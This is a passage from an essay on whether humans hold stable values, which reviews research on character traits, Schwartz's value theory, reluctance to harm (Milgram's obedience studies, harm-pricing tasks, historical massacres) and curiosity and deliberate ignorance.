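These explanations work well for the alley and the screams but badly for the telephones, since finding no coin in the slot is no reason to leave papers on the floor. Still, picking up papers is a small kindness that takes a little trouble, so someone who cared a little about strangers might easily go either way.

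It is also unclear how far laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2019 study by Philpot and colleagues, who examined 219 surveillance recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the recordings. This suggests that victims are likely to get help, but not that any given bystander is likely to provide it, since on average about 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened.

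Other critics appeal to averages. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2017), in *Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation*, argue that aggregated behaviour is highly predictable even where virtues are concerned, and that people differ in broad virtues. This is a good answer to the claim that broad traits do not exist, but a weaker one to Doris's example of whether a courageous man will do his duty on a sinking ship. Most people are on a sinking ship at most once, and a man's average behaviour is little help in predicting what he will do on that one occasion.

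The philosopher Christian Miller thinks most people have *mixed traits*, which are broad but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A mixed trait might include tendencies to help when cheerful and to hold back when helping could be embarrassing. Someone with this trait would look inconsistent to anyone who expected compassion or callousness, but her behaviour could form a stable if–then profile.

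Miller's proposal seems to suit value claims better than the traditional virtues do. Aristotle thought virtue was rare, so an experiment in which most people fall short of it would hardly have surprised him. Ruth can value other people's safety and also dread making a scene. When the two conflict, her hesitation shows she isn't perfectly compassionate, but it doesn't show that other people's safety means nothing to her.

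### Values as goals across situations

Psychologists who study values usually ask people about them directly. In *Basic Human Values*, Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Under this definition, the goal must apply across a range of situations, but no particular act has to.

Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values. *Benevolence* is concern for people one regularly deals with, while *universalism* extends to everyone and to nature, which would include Ruth's wasps. *Self-direction* covers thinking, choosing and exploring independently. *Conformity* means restraining impulses that might harm others or violate social expectations. Schwartz notes that benevolence and conformity both encourage cooperation, but that people who act from conformity cooperate to avoid bad consequences for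 themselves. Ruth and Colm differ in roughly this way.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, reflect similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For instance, someone who pursues her own success may have less time for people who need her help. He reports evidence for this structure from 67 countries, although later work suggests that it fits some samples better than others.

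In Shalom Schwartz's original questionnaire, people rate several dozen items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for "opposed to my values" to 7 for "of supreme importance". A later questionnaire describes people with various aims and asks respondents how similar each one is to them. Since some respondents rate everything as important, researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings. If Ruth and Colm both give benevolence 5, but Ruth's average is 4 and Colm's is 5, her adjusted score is +1 and his is 0.

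Value scores are fairly stable. Pooled results from 35 studies suggest that major life events change them only slightly on average, though results differ widely between studies. But people's values could be stable without having much effect on their behaviour, so researchers have to compare value scores with behaviour.

In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's value scores with how often they reported doing things that express each value. The link was strong for stimulation (wanting novelty and excitement) and tradition, moderate for universalism and self-direction, and weak for benevolence and conformity. Because people reported their own behaviour, some of the agreement may reflect how they like to see themselves.

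Experiments on cheating avoid this problem. Typically, participants roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number, so researchers can detect cheating when a group reports more high numbers than chance would produce. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour to estimate how it relates to "honesty-humility", a personality trait that earlier research had linked to less cheating. Results for traits may not apply to values, though. *Personality traits and personal values* combined 60 studies and found consistent but generally modest relationships between the five main personality traits and Schwartz's values. Research on values themselves has found more unethical behaviour among people who emphasise power and achievement, and less among those who emphasise universalism and benevolence.

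Bardi and Schwartz suggested that benevolence was only weakly related to behaviour because of social pressure. Most people help their friends and colleagues because others expect it, whatever their benevolence score. A better test of whether Ruth's score makes a difference would be to watch her where nobody expects her help, such as when a stranger's shopping bag splits on a street she will never visit again.

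## Not wanting to harm others

Most people would agree that humans in general do not want to harm others. This value claim fits ordinary life well, since on most days most people don't deliberately hurt anyone. But this behaviour could have several explanations, and researchers have persuaded many ordinary people to do things they thought would hurt a stranger.

### An aversion, a rule and a preference

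Ruth might have an *aversion* to doing harm, meaning that hurting somebody feels horrible to her while she does it. She might follow a *rule* against doing harm, much as the umpire follows his rule about calls. Or she might have a *preference* for less harm in the world, whoever causes it. Any of these would make her check the bottom of a lift shaft, so her daily work doesn't reveal which she has. The cases that separate them are stranger:

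| Situation | Aversion to doing harm | Rule against doing harm | Preference for less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can jolt one stranger to spare five others | She hesitates, especially if she has to hold his arm | She refuses | She does it |
| She can fire a gun she knows is fake at an actor | She dislikes it | She has no objection | She has no objection |
| She can pay to stop a jolt that somebody else is about to give | She has no reason to pay | The rule doesn't require it | She pays if the price is low enough |

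Philosophers' best-known version of the first row involves a runaway trolley about to kill five workers. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes two ways to save them. You can flip a switch that sends the trolley towards a single worker, or push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. One person dies and five live in both cases, but people are much less likely to think it permissible to push the man.

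Someone who only preferred less harm, or who had a flat rule against killing, would treat the two cases alike. An aversion that grows with physical contact explains the difference better, as does a subtler rule, perhaps one against using a person's body as a tool. These are also only judgements about a story, and people may act differently in real life.

### Milgram's shock generator

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he told them was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts. Each teacher was given a real 45-volt shock as a sample, but the learner never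 received one. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him.

When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter had four prods to use in order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. He could keep his $4.50 whatever he did.

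Fourteen psychology students at Yale had predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would go to 450 volts. Of the 40 men, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. One businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but obeyed to the end. Some of the other men stayed calm throughout. Milgram concluded that many participants were acting against their own values. He described a conflict between a disposition not to harm people and a tendency to obey those who seem to be legitimate authorities.

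A sceptic could reply that a man who goes on pressing switches has shown us what he values. On the utility reading he has shown only that something else counted for more, and to find out whether the learner's pain counted at all, we need to see what happens when the rest of the situation changes. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the results. These are some of them:

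| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else presses the switches while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| The learner screams in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
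| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

The condition in the last row is the most direct test of whether people *want* to harm others, and its results suggest that they don't. Milgram reported in his 1974 book that 38 of the 40 participants never went above 150 volts, the level at which the learner first demanded to be let out.

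The rows about closeness fit an aversion better than a preference for less harm, because the learner would suffer just as much in the next room. Sitting beside him may also make his pain more convincing. The first row is also hard to explain by a preference for less harm. These participants were helping to run a session in which a man was apparently in agony, and almost all of them continued as long as somebody else pressed the switches.

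Across 21 of the versions, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to the end. That percentage depends on which versions Milgram happened to run, so it doesn't show that most people defy such orders. More sessions like those in the first row, for example, would have raised it.

### Later sessions and old recordings

In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger repeated the procedure with 70 participants but stopped at 150 volts to spare them the worst of it. He chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past it had continued to the end. The Psychologist reports that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of those willing to continue had gone on to the end, about 55% of Burger's whole group would have reached 450 volts. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used a similar method in Poland and reported in 2017 that 90% of their 80 participants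 were willing to go as far as the tenth switch.

Participants in Milgram's obedience experiments often resisted even when they obeyed. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiment* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 of the original recordings, which found that both obedient and defiant participants tried to resist the experimenter. Milgram's book mentions people who stressed the right answer as they read out the options, and others who gave weaker shocks than instructed once the experimenter had left the room.

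*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* tested the first of these tricks. The 40 participants in its simulated version of the experiment emphasised the correct word more than a comparison group of 20 people who read the same words without the simulation. Emphasising the word is better evidence of concern than protesting, since it could have spared the learner some shocks.

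A popular explanation of the obedience is *engaged followership*. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, describes this as people's willingness to do bad things that they see as morally good because those things serve a greater cause, in this case science. In Burger's sessions, nobody continued after hearing the fourth prod, which would be odd if people simply obeyed orders. The second prod, by contrast, appeals to what the experiment requires.

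A recent study of the recordings makes this explanation harder to accept. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 sessions against the five steps that the teacher had to complete for each shock. Obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4% of these sequences, compared with 30.6% for defiant participants before they refused. The obedient participants' most common violation was to read the next question while the learner was screaming, so that he couldn't hear it and was bound to get it wrong. People committed to the memory research would presumably have waited until he could hear. Reading on also made things worse for the learner, though Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that they can't tell from the tapes whether panic, forgetfulness or something else was responsible.

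### Whether they thought the shocks were real

Someone who thinks the learner is acting can press every switch without violating a rule against harm or a preference for less harm, so it matters how many participants believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims about obedience* (Dolan, 2019) quotes Perry as saying that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

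Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris, the philosopher who attacked the idea of broad character traits, reject this interpretation, which they call the incredulity hypothesis in the subtitle of their paper *True believers* (2024). In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they argue that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why anyone would get so upset about shocks they knew were fake.

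The two sides seem to be describing much the same answers differently, since the difference between defiant and obedient participants can be called clear or small. According to Milgram's book, 62.5% of defiant participants and 47.9% of obedient ones said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. Adding those who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real raises the figures to about 85% and 74%.

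A more useful comparison is between the obedience rates of believers and everyone else. Dolan reports that 56% of the people who completed the questionnaire had defied the experimenter. Combined with Milgram's figures, this implies that about 38% of those who fully believed in the shocks went to 450 volts, compared with about 52% of everyone else. Disbelief therefore accounts for some of the obedience, but probably not most of it. The true gap may be smaller than 14 percentage points, because men who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to remember having doubts.

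The experimenter assured participants that the shocks caused no permanent damage, so many may have thought they were hurting a man badly but not injuring him, which is still harm.

### What people will pay to prevent a shock

Molly Crockett and colleagues published a more precise measure in 2014. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* describes their task, in which a "decider" chose between options that combined different amounts of money with different numbers of painful shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the decider on some trials and to an anonymous stranger on others. On average, deciders gave up about 20p for each shock they spared themselves and about 40p for each one they spared the stranger.

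Crockett's model of these choices compares the more harmful option with the less harmful one:

*V* = (1 − *κ*) × extra money − *κ* × extra shocks

A decider tends to take the harmful option when *V* is above zero. If *κ* (kappa) is 0, she doesn't mind the shocks, and if it is 1, no sum is enough. She is indifferent when the extra money per shock, in pounds, equals *κ* ÷ (1 − *κ*). Someone who is indifferent at 20p per shock therefore has a *κ* of about 0.17, and someone who is indifferent at 40p has a *κ* of about 0.29. The model fitted best when each person had separate values of *κ* for her own pain and the stranger's.

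A person with a strict rule against harming others would have a *κ* of 1 for the stranger. The average participant was far below that, and would have given somebody 20 shocks for £10. But the price was still above zero, even though it was hard for anyone to find out what a particular decider had done. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes a recent version of the task in which the researchers promised participants that their choices would be anonymous and confidential. Colm, who behaves well because he fears the police, would have no reason to pay 40p.

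It is less certain that people care more about a stranger's pain than their own. Participants in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, who only imagined the shocks, also showed this pattern. They chose fewer shocks and less money on 46% of trials when the stranger would be shocked and on 37% when they themselves would be. In 2025, however, Hong Zhang, Yinmei Ni and Jian Li reported that the pattern disappeared when people were avoiding a loss of money rather than gaining it. The exact prices may also be somewhat arbitrary, like the business students' prices for keyboards, so the safer finding is that most people will pay something to prevent the shocks.

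The price people put on a stranger's pain may reflect concern for the stranger. In a study of people with dementia, *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, those who were less averse to harming others also showed less empathic concern. Aversion to harming themselves was not significantly associated with empathic concern. But the sample was small, and the estimates for the two kinds of aversion were close enough that chance could explain the difference.

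### Imagined choices and real ones

Imagined choices can mislead. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues compared them with real ones in *What we say and what we do* (2012), using a task called Pain versus Gain. In one version, described in *Moral Chivalry*, the decider starts with £20 and makes 20 decisions. Each time, she can give up to £1 to make it less likely that another person receives a painful but harmless shock. The experimenters multiply what she has left by up to ten, so she could go home with £200.

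FeldmanHall and colleagues predicted that real money would make people less reluctant to harm others, and it did. Participants who faced the real choice kept more of the money than those who imagined it. When the researchers added details to the imagined version, such as exactly how much money was available, people's answers moved closer to what others did in the real one. This is compatible with Crockett's finding, because people can value a stranger's comfort above their own and still give it up for less money than they expected.

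In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues found a related gap in the case that best separates a rule against harm from a preference for less harm. Participants stood in front of two cages, one containing five mice and the other containing one. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful shock, but participants could press a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to written trolley problems didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

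This is fairly good evidence that most people don't follow a strict rule against harming one creature to spare five. It is weaker evidence about harming people, because the victims were mice and someone may have a strict rule that covers only humans. *Simulating Moral Actions* used human victims, though they were simulated. More participants chose to sacrifice one person to save several when they had to act out the choice than when they judged written dilemmas. In one experiment, they acted it out in virtual reality with a device that felt like a human body.

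The Yale students who predicted 1.2% obedience also overestimated how many people would refuse. People overestimate how firmly they and others would refuse to personally harm someone. They may be reporting the rule they think they should follow.

### Harm that everyone knows is fake

The second row of the earlier table is a good test of an aversion, because the person is certain that nobody will get hurt. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues had participants do things like fire a fake gun into the experimenter's face, after telling them it was harmless. The researchers measured how much participants' small blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress. The vessels tightened more than when people watched somebody else pretend to do the same thing, or did something harmless that took a similar effort.

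A spectator sees the same pretend victim, so if participants had simply felt sorry for him, watching should have been about as stressful as performing the act. Performing the act seems to have been unpleasant in itself. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* suggests that people learn to attach a bad feeling to actions that have usually had bad results, and that the feeling persists even when they know the result will be harmless this time.

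Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, found something similar when participants gave shocks to a computer-generated woman. Everyone knew she wasn't real, but those who could see and hear her tended to react as if she were, even physiologically. This weakens one argument against the incredulity hypothesis. If people become distressed about a victim they know is fictional, the sweating and trembling in Milgram's laboratory don't prove that his participants believed the shocks were real.

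The feeling can also fade when the harm appears to be real. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, participants operated a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds but only made a noise, and they felt less bad about the killing when they were further away. Distress therefore seems to depend more on how the act looks and feels than on how much harm it does.

### Bystanders on camera

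When bystanders break up a fight between strangers, they provide evidence of a preference for less harm, because neither an aversion to doing harm nor a rule against doing it gives them a reason to step in. In the surveillance recordings that Richard Philpot and colleagues studied, at least one person intervened in about nine out of ten incidents, though most of those present did not.

The people who held back weren't necessarily indifferent. One person may be enough to pull two men apart, and a fifth could get in the way. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology*, which reviews the research on such footage, reports that whether bystanders succeed in calming a fight depends partly on how many there are and how well they coordinate. People were no less likely to intervene when the incident was more dangerous. The review also reports that those who intervened ran little risk of becoming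 victims themselves, so helping may, on average, be less dangerous than it looks.

*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of many earlier studies which found that the presence of others doesn't discourage people from intervening in violent or dangerous emergencies, and may even encourage them. Participants in the laboratory experiment with the crash and the screams could not see what had happened, so they had more reason to doubt that somebody needed help than witnesses to a street fight would.

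Some people who intervene may be protecting friends or enjoying the fight. A study of footage from Amsterdam, *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists*, found that outsiders tended to match the aggression of the person they were dealing with. Someone who shoves an attacker off his victim may be reducing the total harm, but he is willing to do a little harm himself to achieve this.

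### What persists across the settings

Whether people harm others varies widely with the situation. Between 2.5% and 92.5% of Milgram's participants went to 450 volts, depending on the version of the experiment. Distress is more widespread, but it arises even when no harm is possible, and some of Milgram's obedient participants showed little of it. People try to reduce harm in settings as different as the street and the virtual laboratory, but the participants who read their questions over the learner's screams weren't helping him. Such efforts seem to depend on whether the person has an acceptable way to help.

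Reluctance to hurt others is the best candidate for a behavioural invariant. In each of these settings, most people seem to need a reason to hurt somebody, though the reason can be feeble. When participants could choose the level of the shock, nearly all of them kept it low. Crockett's deciders did it for money, and Milgram's participants continued under pressure from an experimenter, though they often tried to get out of it.

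The claim that people are reluctant to harm others needs a test it could fail, because "reluctance" could otherwise be used to explain any behaviour. Suppose someone has two options that are equally good for her and for everyone else, except that one hurts a stranger. If the claim is true, she will nearly always choose the other. If many people chose the harmful option, or chose at random, the claim would be false.

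The stranger must also have done nothing to provoke her. In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, people could pay to take money away from group members who had contributed little to a shared project. 84% of participants did so at least once, although they would never be grouped with the same people again. People who think somebody deserves to suffer may want to harm him, and can enjoy doing it.

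No single aversion, rule or preference explains all of this reluctance. A strict rule fits worst, given the findings about prices and mice. An aversion explains why touching the learner made people stop sooner, but not why anyone breaks up a fight between strangers in the street. A preference for less harm explains that, but not why 37 of 40 participants kept reading out questions while somebody else pressed the switches. Most people probably have both a moderate aversion to doing harm and a moderate preference for less of it, and either can be outweighed.

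### Contrived laboratories and real wars

A defender of the value claim could object that these failures come from contrived conditions, and Milgram's laboratory was certainly contrived. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites historical research suggesting that he repeatedly adjusted the procedure until it produced a high rate of compliance. Milgram pointed out that participants were in an unfamiliar situation, had little time to think and could not discuss it with anybody. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods. If somebody searches for conditions under which people will hurt a stranger and finds them, this shows that such conditions exist, but not that they are common.

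Psychologists distinguish two ways a study can be unrealistic, which *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* explains in connection with the trolley problem. A study lacks *experimental realism* if participants don't find it engaging or take it seriously, and it lacks *mundane realism* if it resembles nothing in everyday life. The trolley problem lacks both. Researchers can reduce these faults, and *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that people found dilemmas based on historical events more realistic and engaging. Milgram's procedure lacks only mundane realism, at least for participants who believed in the shocks, since they took it very seriously.

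An obvious objection is that wars and massacres are not contrived counterexamples. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of nearly 500 German reserve policemen, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen men accepted. Others asked to stop or slipped away after the shooting began, but Browning estimated that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot continued until the end.

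The policemen were under a real authority and firing real guns, and their commander had given them a way out. So the defender can't dismiss every failure as an artefact of the laboratory. Both the policemen and Milgram's participants faced an authority that seemed legitimate, and colleagues or an experimenter who expected them to go on. These conditions are fairly common in armies and, in a milder form, in offices.

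The policemen's behaviour on that first day is compatible with reluctance, and Browning describes men who were shaken and sickened afterwards. Their later behaviour is a bigger problem for the value claim. The battalion took part in many more killings, and Browning found that most of the men became used to them, while some became enthusiastic. Their reluctance was real but wore off with practice, so a claim about human reluctance can't safely include people who have already killed many times.

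Perpetrators often say they were following orders. According to Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar interviewed people who took part in the mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda, and she argues that we should believe those who say this. Participants in her shock experiments often say the same. Anyone facing blame has a motive to say it, but if it is true, it supports the idea that many people need some pressure before they will kill.

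Even in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, not everyone took part. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people committed violence, or roughly 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men. That is an appalling number, but most men in the group whose leaders were calling for murder did not murder anyone. Some of them were afraid or never had the opportunity, so we can't count them all as people who did not want to do harm.

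## Curiosity

When we say that people don't want to harm others, we at least name what they avoid. It is harder to name what a curious person wants. Ruth spent most of a holiday trying to explain the hotel's hot tap. She wanted the true explanation, whatever it was, and lost interest in the tap once she had it.

On the utility reading, we could give a high number to the outcome "Ruth knows why the tap runs cold", but nobody could have listed that outcome before she turned on the tap, and next year she will be curious about things she has not yet heard of. The invariant reading is hard to apply for a different reason. What Ruth does changes with every question, and the behaviour that showed her curiosity ends when she finds the answer. Unlike Marta, who kept the gap between her children's totals steady, Ruth isn't holding anything at a steady level.

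### When information is worth paying for

People often want information because it helps them get something else. Suppose a lift has broken down, and Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that the door sensor has failed and a 40% chance that the control board has. She can bring only one spare part. If she brings the right one, she avoids a second trip, and avoiding it is worth £50 to her. Without more information, she brings the sensor, for an expected saving of £30. A colleague at the site offers to run a check first and phone her with the result.

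| The colleague's check | Chance that she brings the right part | Expected saving | Most she should pay for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% | £30 | – |
| Right 60% of the time | 60% | £30 | £0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | £40 | £10 |
| Always right | 100% | £50 | £20 |

Even a poor check gives her some information, but the one in the second row gives her no reason to change which part she packs. If it points to the board, the two faults become equally likely (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6 × 0.4). If her van had room for both parts, even the perfect check would not help her decide what to pack.

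The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. Someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses, and she expects to do better if some possible result would change her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which rests on one inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

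Here *f*(*j*, *k*) is what act *j* contributes to expected utility if the evidence turns out to be *k*. On the left she picks the best act for each result, and on the right she picks one act for all of them. She can't lose by waiting, because she can still choose the act she would have chosen anyway.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given some plausible theories of how they should decide. For simple lotteries, though, the theorem gives a useful baseline, which is that someone who wants information only as a means will pay nothing for an answer that cannot change what she does.

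### Paying for useless answers

People pay for such answers. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a series of lotteries that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal chances. Before each result, participants watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose a set in which a majority of black cards meant a win, or a set whose colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only from winnings. Choosing it could not affect the lottery, and everyone learned the result within about 18 seconds whichever set they chose.

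The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. They clearly preferred these cards when the cards were free, and chose them less often as the price rose. Another 40 people behaved similarly in a second experiment, and chose the informative cards less often when the cards turned over more slowly.

The sums were tiny, but other researchers have tested whether people will wait or endure pain for information. In 2009 Min Jeong Kang and colleagues reported that the more curious people were about the answer to a trivia question, the more willing they were to wait for it or spend scarce tokens on it. In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), Bode, Sun and colleagues used pain. On each of 96 trials, participants saw two sums of money they could win on a coin toss, but not which side of the coin carried which sum. They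 could find out by letting a device heat a patch of their forearm for a few seconds. If they refused, they waited just as long and never learned what they had won on that toss, although the money was still added to their total.

The researchers used temperatures that each person had rated as low, moderate and high pain, which averaged about 38, 42 and 46°C. The 40 participants accepted even the high pain on nearly half the trials, for news about a share of a bonus worth at most 10 Australian dollars.

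In these experiments people could hope for good news, but Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether curiosity would lead people to outcomes that were neutral at best. They told 54 students, who were waiting for what they thought was the real study, that they could pass the time by clicking pens left over from another experiment. Some pens gave an electric shock (60 volts, according to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*). One group had five pens with red stickers, which would shock them, and five with green stickers, which would not. The other group had ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries.

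Students with the yellow pens clicked about five on average. Students with labelled pens clicked about three, two of them red, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. These students knew that a red pen would shock them but may not have known what the shock would feel like, so they may still have had something to be curious about. Boredom must also have played a part, although it can't explain the difference between the groups.

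A second experiment with pens gave a similar result. In a third, students could click 48 buttons, each of which played the sound of either running water or nails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most were marked with a question mark and about 28 when most were labelled, and those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In the last experiment, people chose to uncover fewer pictures of insects such as cockroaches if they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice.

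Hsee and Ruan concluded that curious people don't always weigh the consequences. If so, these students did not "value" the information in the consequentialist sense, even though they reliably sought it. The insect experiment also suggests that people would disown some of this behaviour if they stopped to think. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human curiosity combines an impulse to investigate with enjoyment of investigating and approval of that enjoyment. The students with the pens mostly showed the impulse, while Ruth probably had all three on her holiday.

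### Gaps in knowledge

The most influential explanation is the economist George Loewenstein's. *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation, a little like hunger, that arises when someone notices a gap in what she knows. This explains why curiosity can be intense but brief, why people act on it impulsively, and why the answer often disappoints them.

It also explains why people are curious about some things and not others. Someone who knows nothing about a subject won't notice any particular gap in their knowledge. In one of Loewenstein's examples, a person who knows three of the fifty US state capitals thinks of herself as knowing three, while a person who knows 47 thinks of herself as *not* knowing three. The second person should be more curious, even though she has less left to learn.

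If curiosity is a kind of deprivation, as Loewenstein argues, the uncertainty behind it should be unpleasant. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* describes two experiments with lotteries. Participants rated how happy they were that a lottery would take place in one experiment, and how curious they were about the result in the other. More uncertain lotteries made people more curious but less happy.

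But the gap can't be the whole explanation. In the lottery experiments of *Curiosity or savouring?*, people became more curious as the result became less certain, but they were also more curious about gains than about losses. A gap is the same size whether it concerns winning money or losing it. *The demand for and avoidance of information* therefore adds a second motive: people seek answers to questions they like thinking about and avoid answers to questions they don't.

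### Preferring not to know

Some questions are so unpleasant that hardly anyone wants the answer. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra’s Regret*, studied what they call *deliberate ignorance*, which means choosing not to know something of personal interest even when the information is free. Interviewers visited 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain and asked each of them about ten events. These are some of the German answers:

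| Would you want to know... | No |
|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| how a recorded football match ended, while you are watching it? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything they were asked about. But Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero deliberately picked events that people seemed likely to prefer not to know about, so the result is weaker evidence against human curiosity than it seems. Ten questions about how magic tricks work might have given the opposite impression.

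Good's theorem assumes that information affects people only through their choices. On that assumption, it seems to recommend knowing when your partner will die, since you could then plan your savings and your time together. But knowing the date could also make every day before it worse. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose that people compare the most they could regret if they find out with the most they could regret if they don't. Suppose that learning you will die young would lower your satisfaction with life by 50, learning you will live to an average age would leave it unchanged, and learning you will live long would raise it by 20. You could regret finding out by as much as 50 and not finding out by as much as 20, so you would rather not know.

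These questions were hypothetical, and nobody can really offer people the date of their death. People's actual choices point the same way, but less dramatically. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a finding that about 20% of adults at risk of HIV in Malawi chose not to learn their test results, even when researchers offered them money to find out. *Uncertainty about paternity* (2024), by the same two psychologists, describes an estimate for East Germany, where the secret police had kept files on citizens. About 40% of adults believed there was a file on them, and more than half of those never read it.

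They also found that only 4% of fathers in Germany and Spain said they had taken a DNA paternity test, although more than a third of German men without children said they would take one if they became fathers. This is weaker evidence of deliberate ignorance, because many fathers may have no doubts about paternity.

Reviews suggest that "not wanting to know" covers several things. In a 2017 review, Russell Golman, David Hagmann and Loewenstein include the example of investors who check their portfolios less often when the market has fallen. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues classify the theories in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* and point out that standard economic models can't produce deliberate ignorance in any meaningful way if looking takes no money or effort and the person can look in private.

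### One generalisation or several

People will usually take some trouble to answer a specific question that has caught their attention, even if the answer is useless to them. This assumes that the answer is easy to get and that they don't expect any possible answer to be hard to live with or to spoil a surprise. "People are curious" is less accurate without these conditions, and it is false if it means that people want the answer to every question that concerns them.

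To keep the claim testable, an observer would have to ask people beforehand which answers they dread and which surprises they enjoy, rather than explain away counterexamples afterwards. For example, it would have counted against the claim if participants in the card experiment had chosen the informative and the meaningless cards equally often when both were free. The claim also seems to hold under stress, since Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023), in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, found that stressed people kept seeking useless information about lotteries.

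It is less clear that this behaviour comes from a single trait, and Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023) argue in *The non-unitary nature of information preference* that it does not. In the German survey, people's answers about the time of their own death had a correlation of 0.83 with their answers about its cause, but the answers about the five more pleasant events correlated at only 0.14 on average. Scores on a curiosity questionnaire also did not predict who would accept pain for information about a coin toss, while more anxious people accepted mild pain more often.

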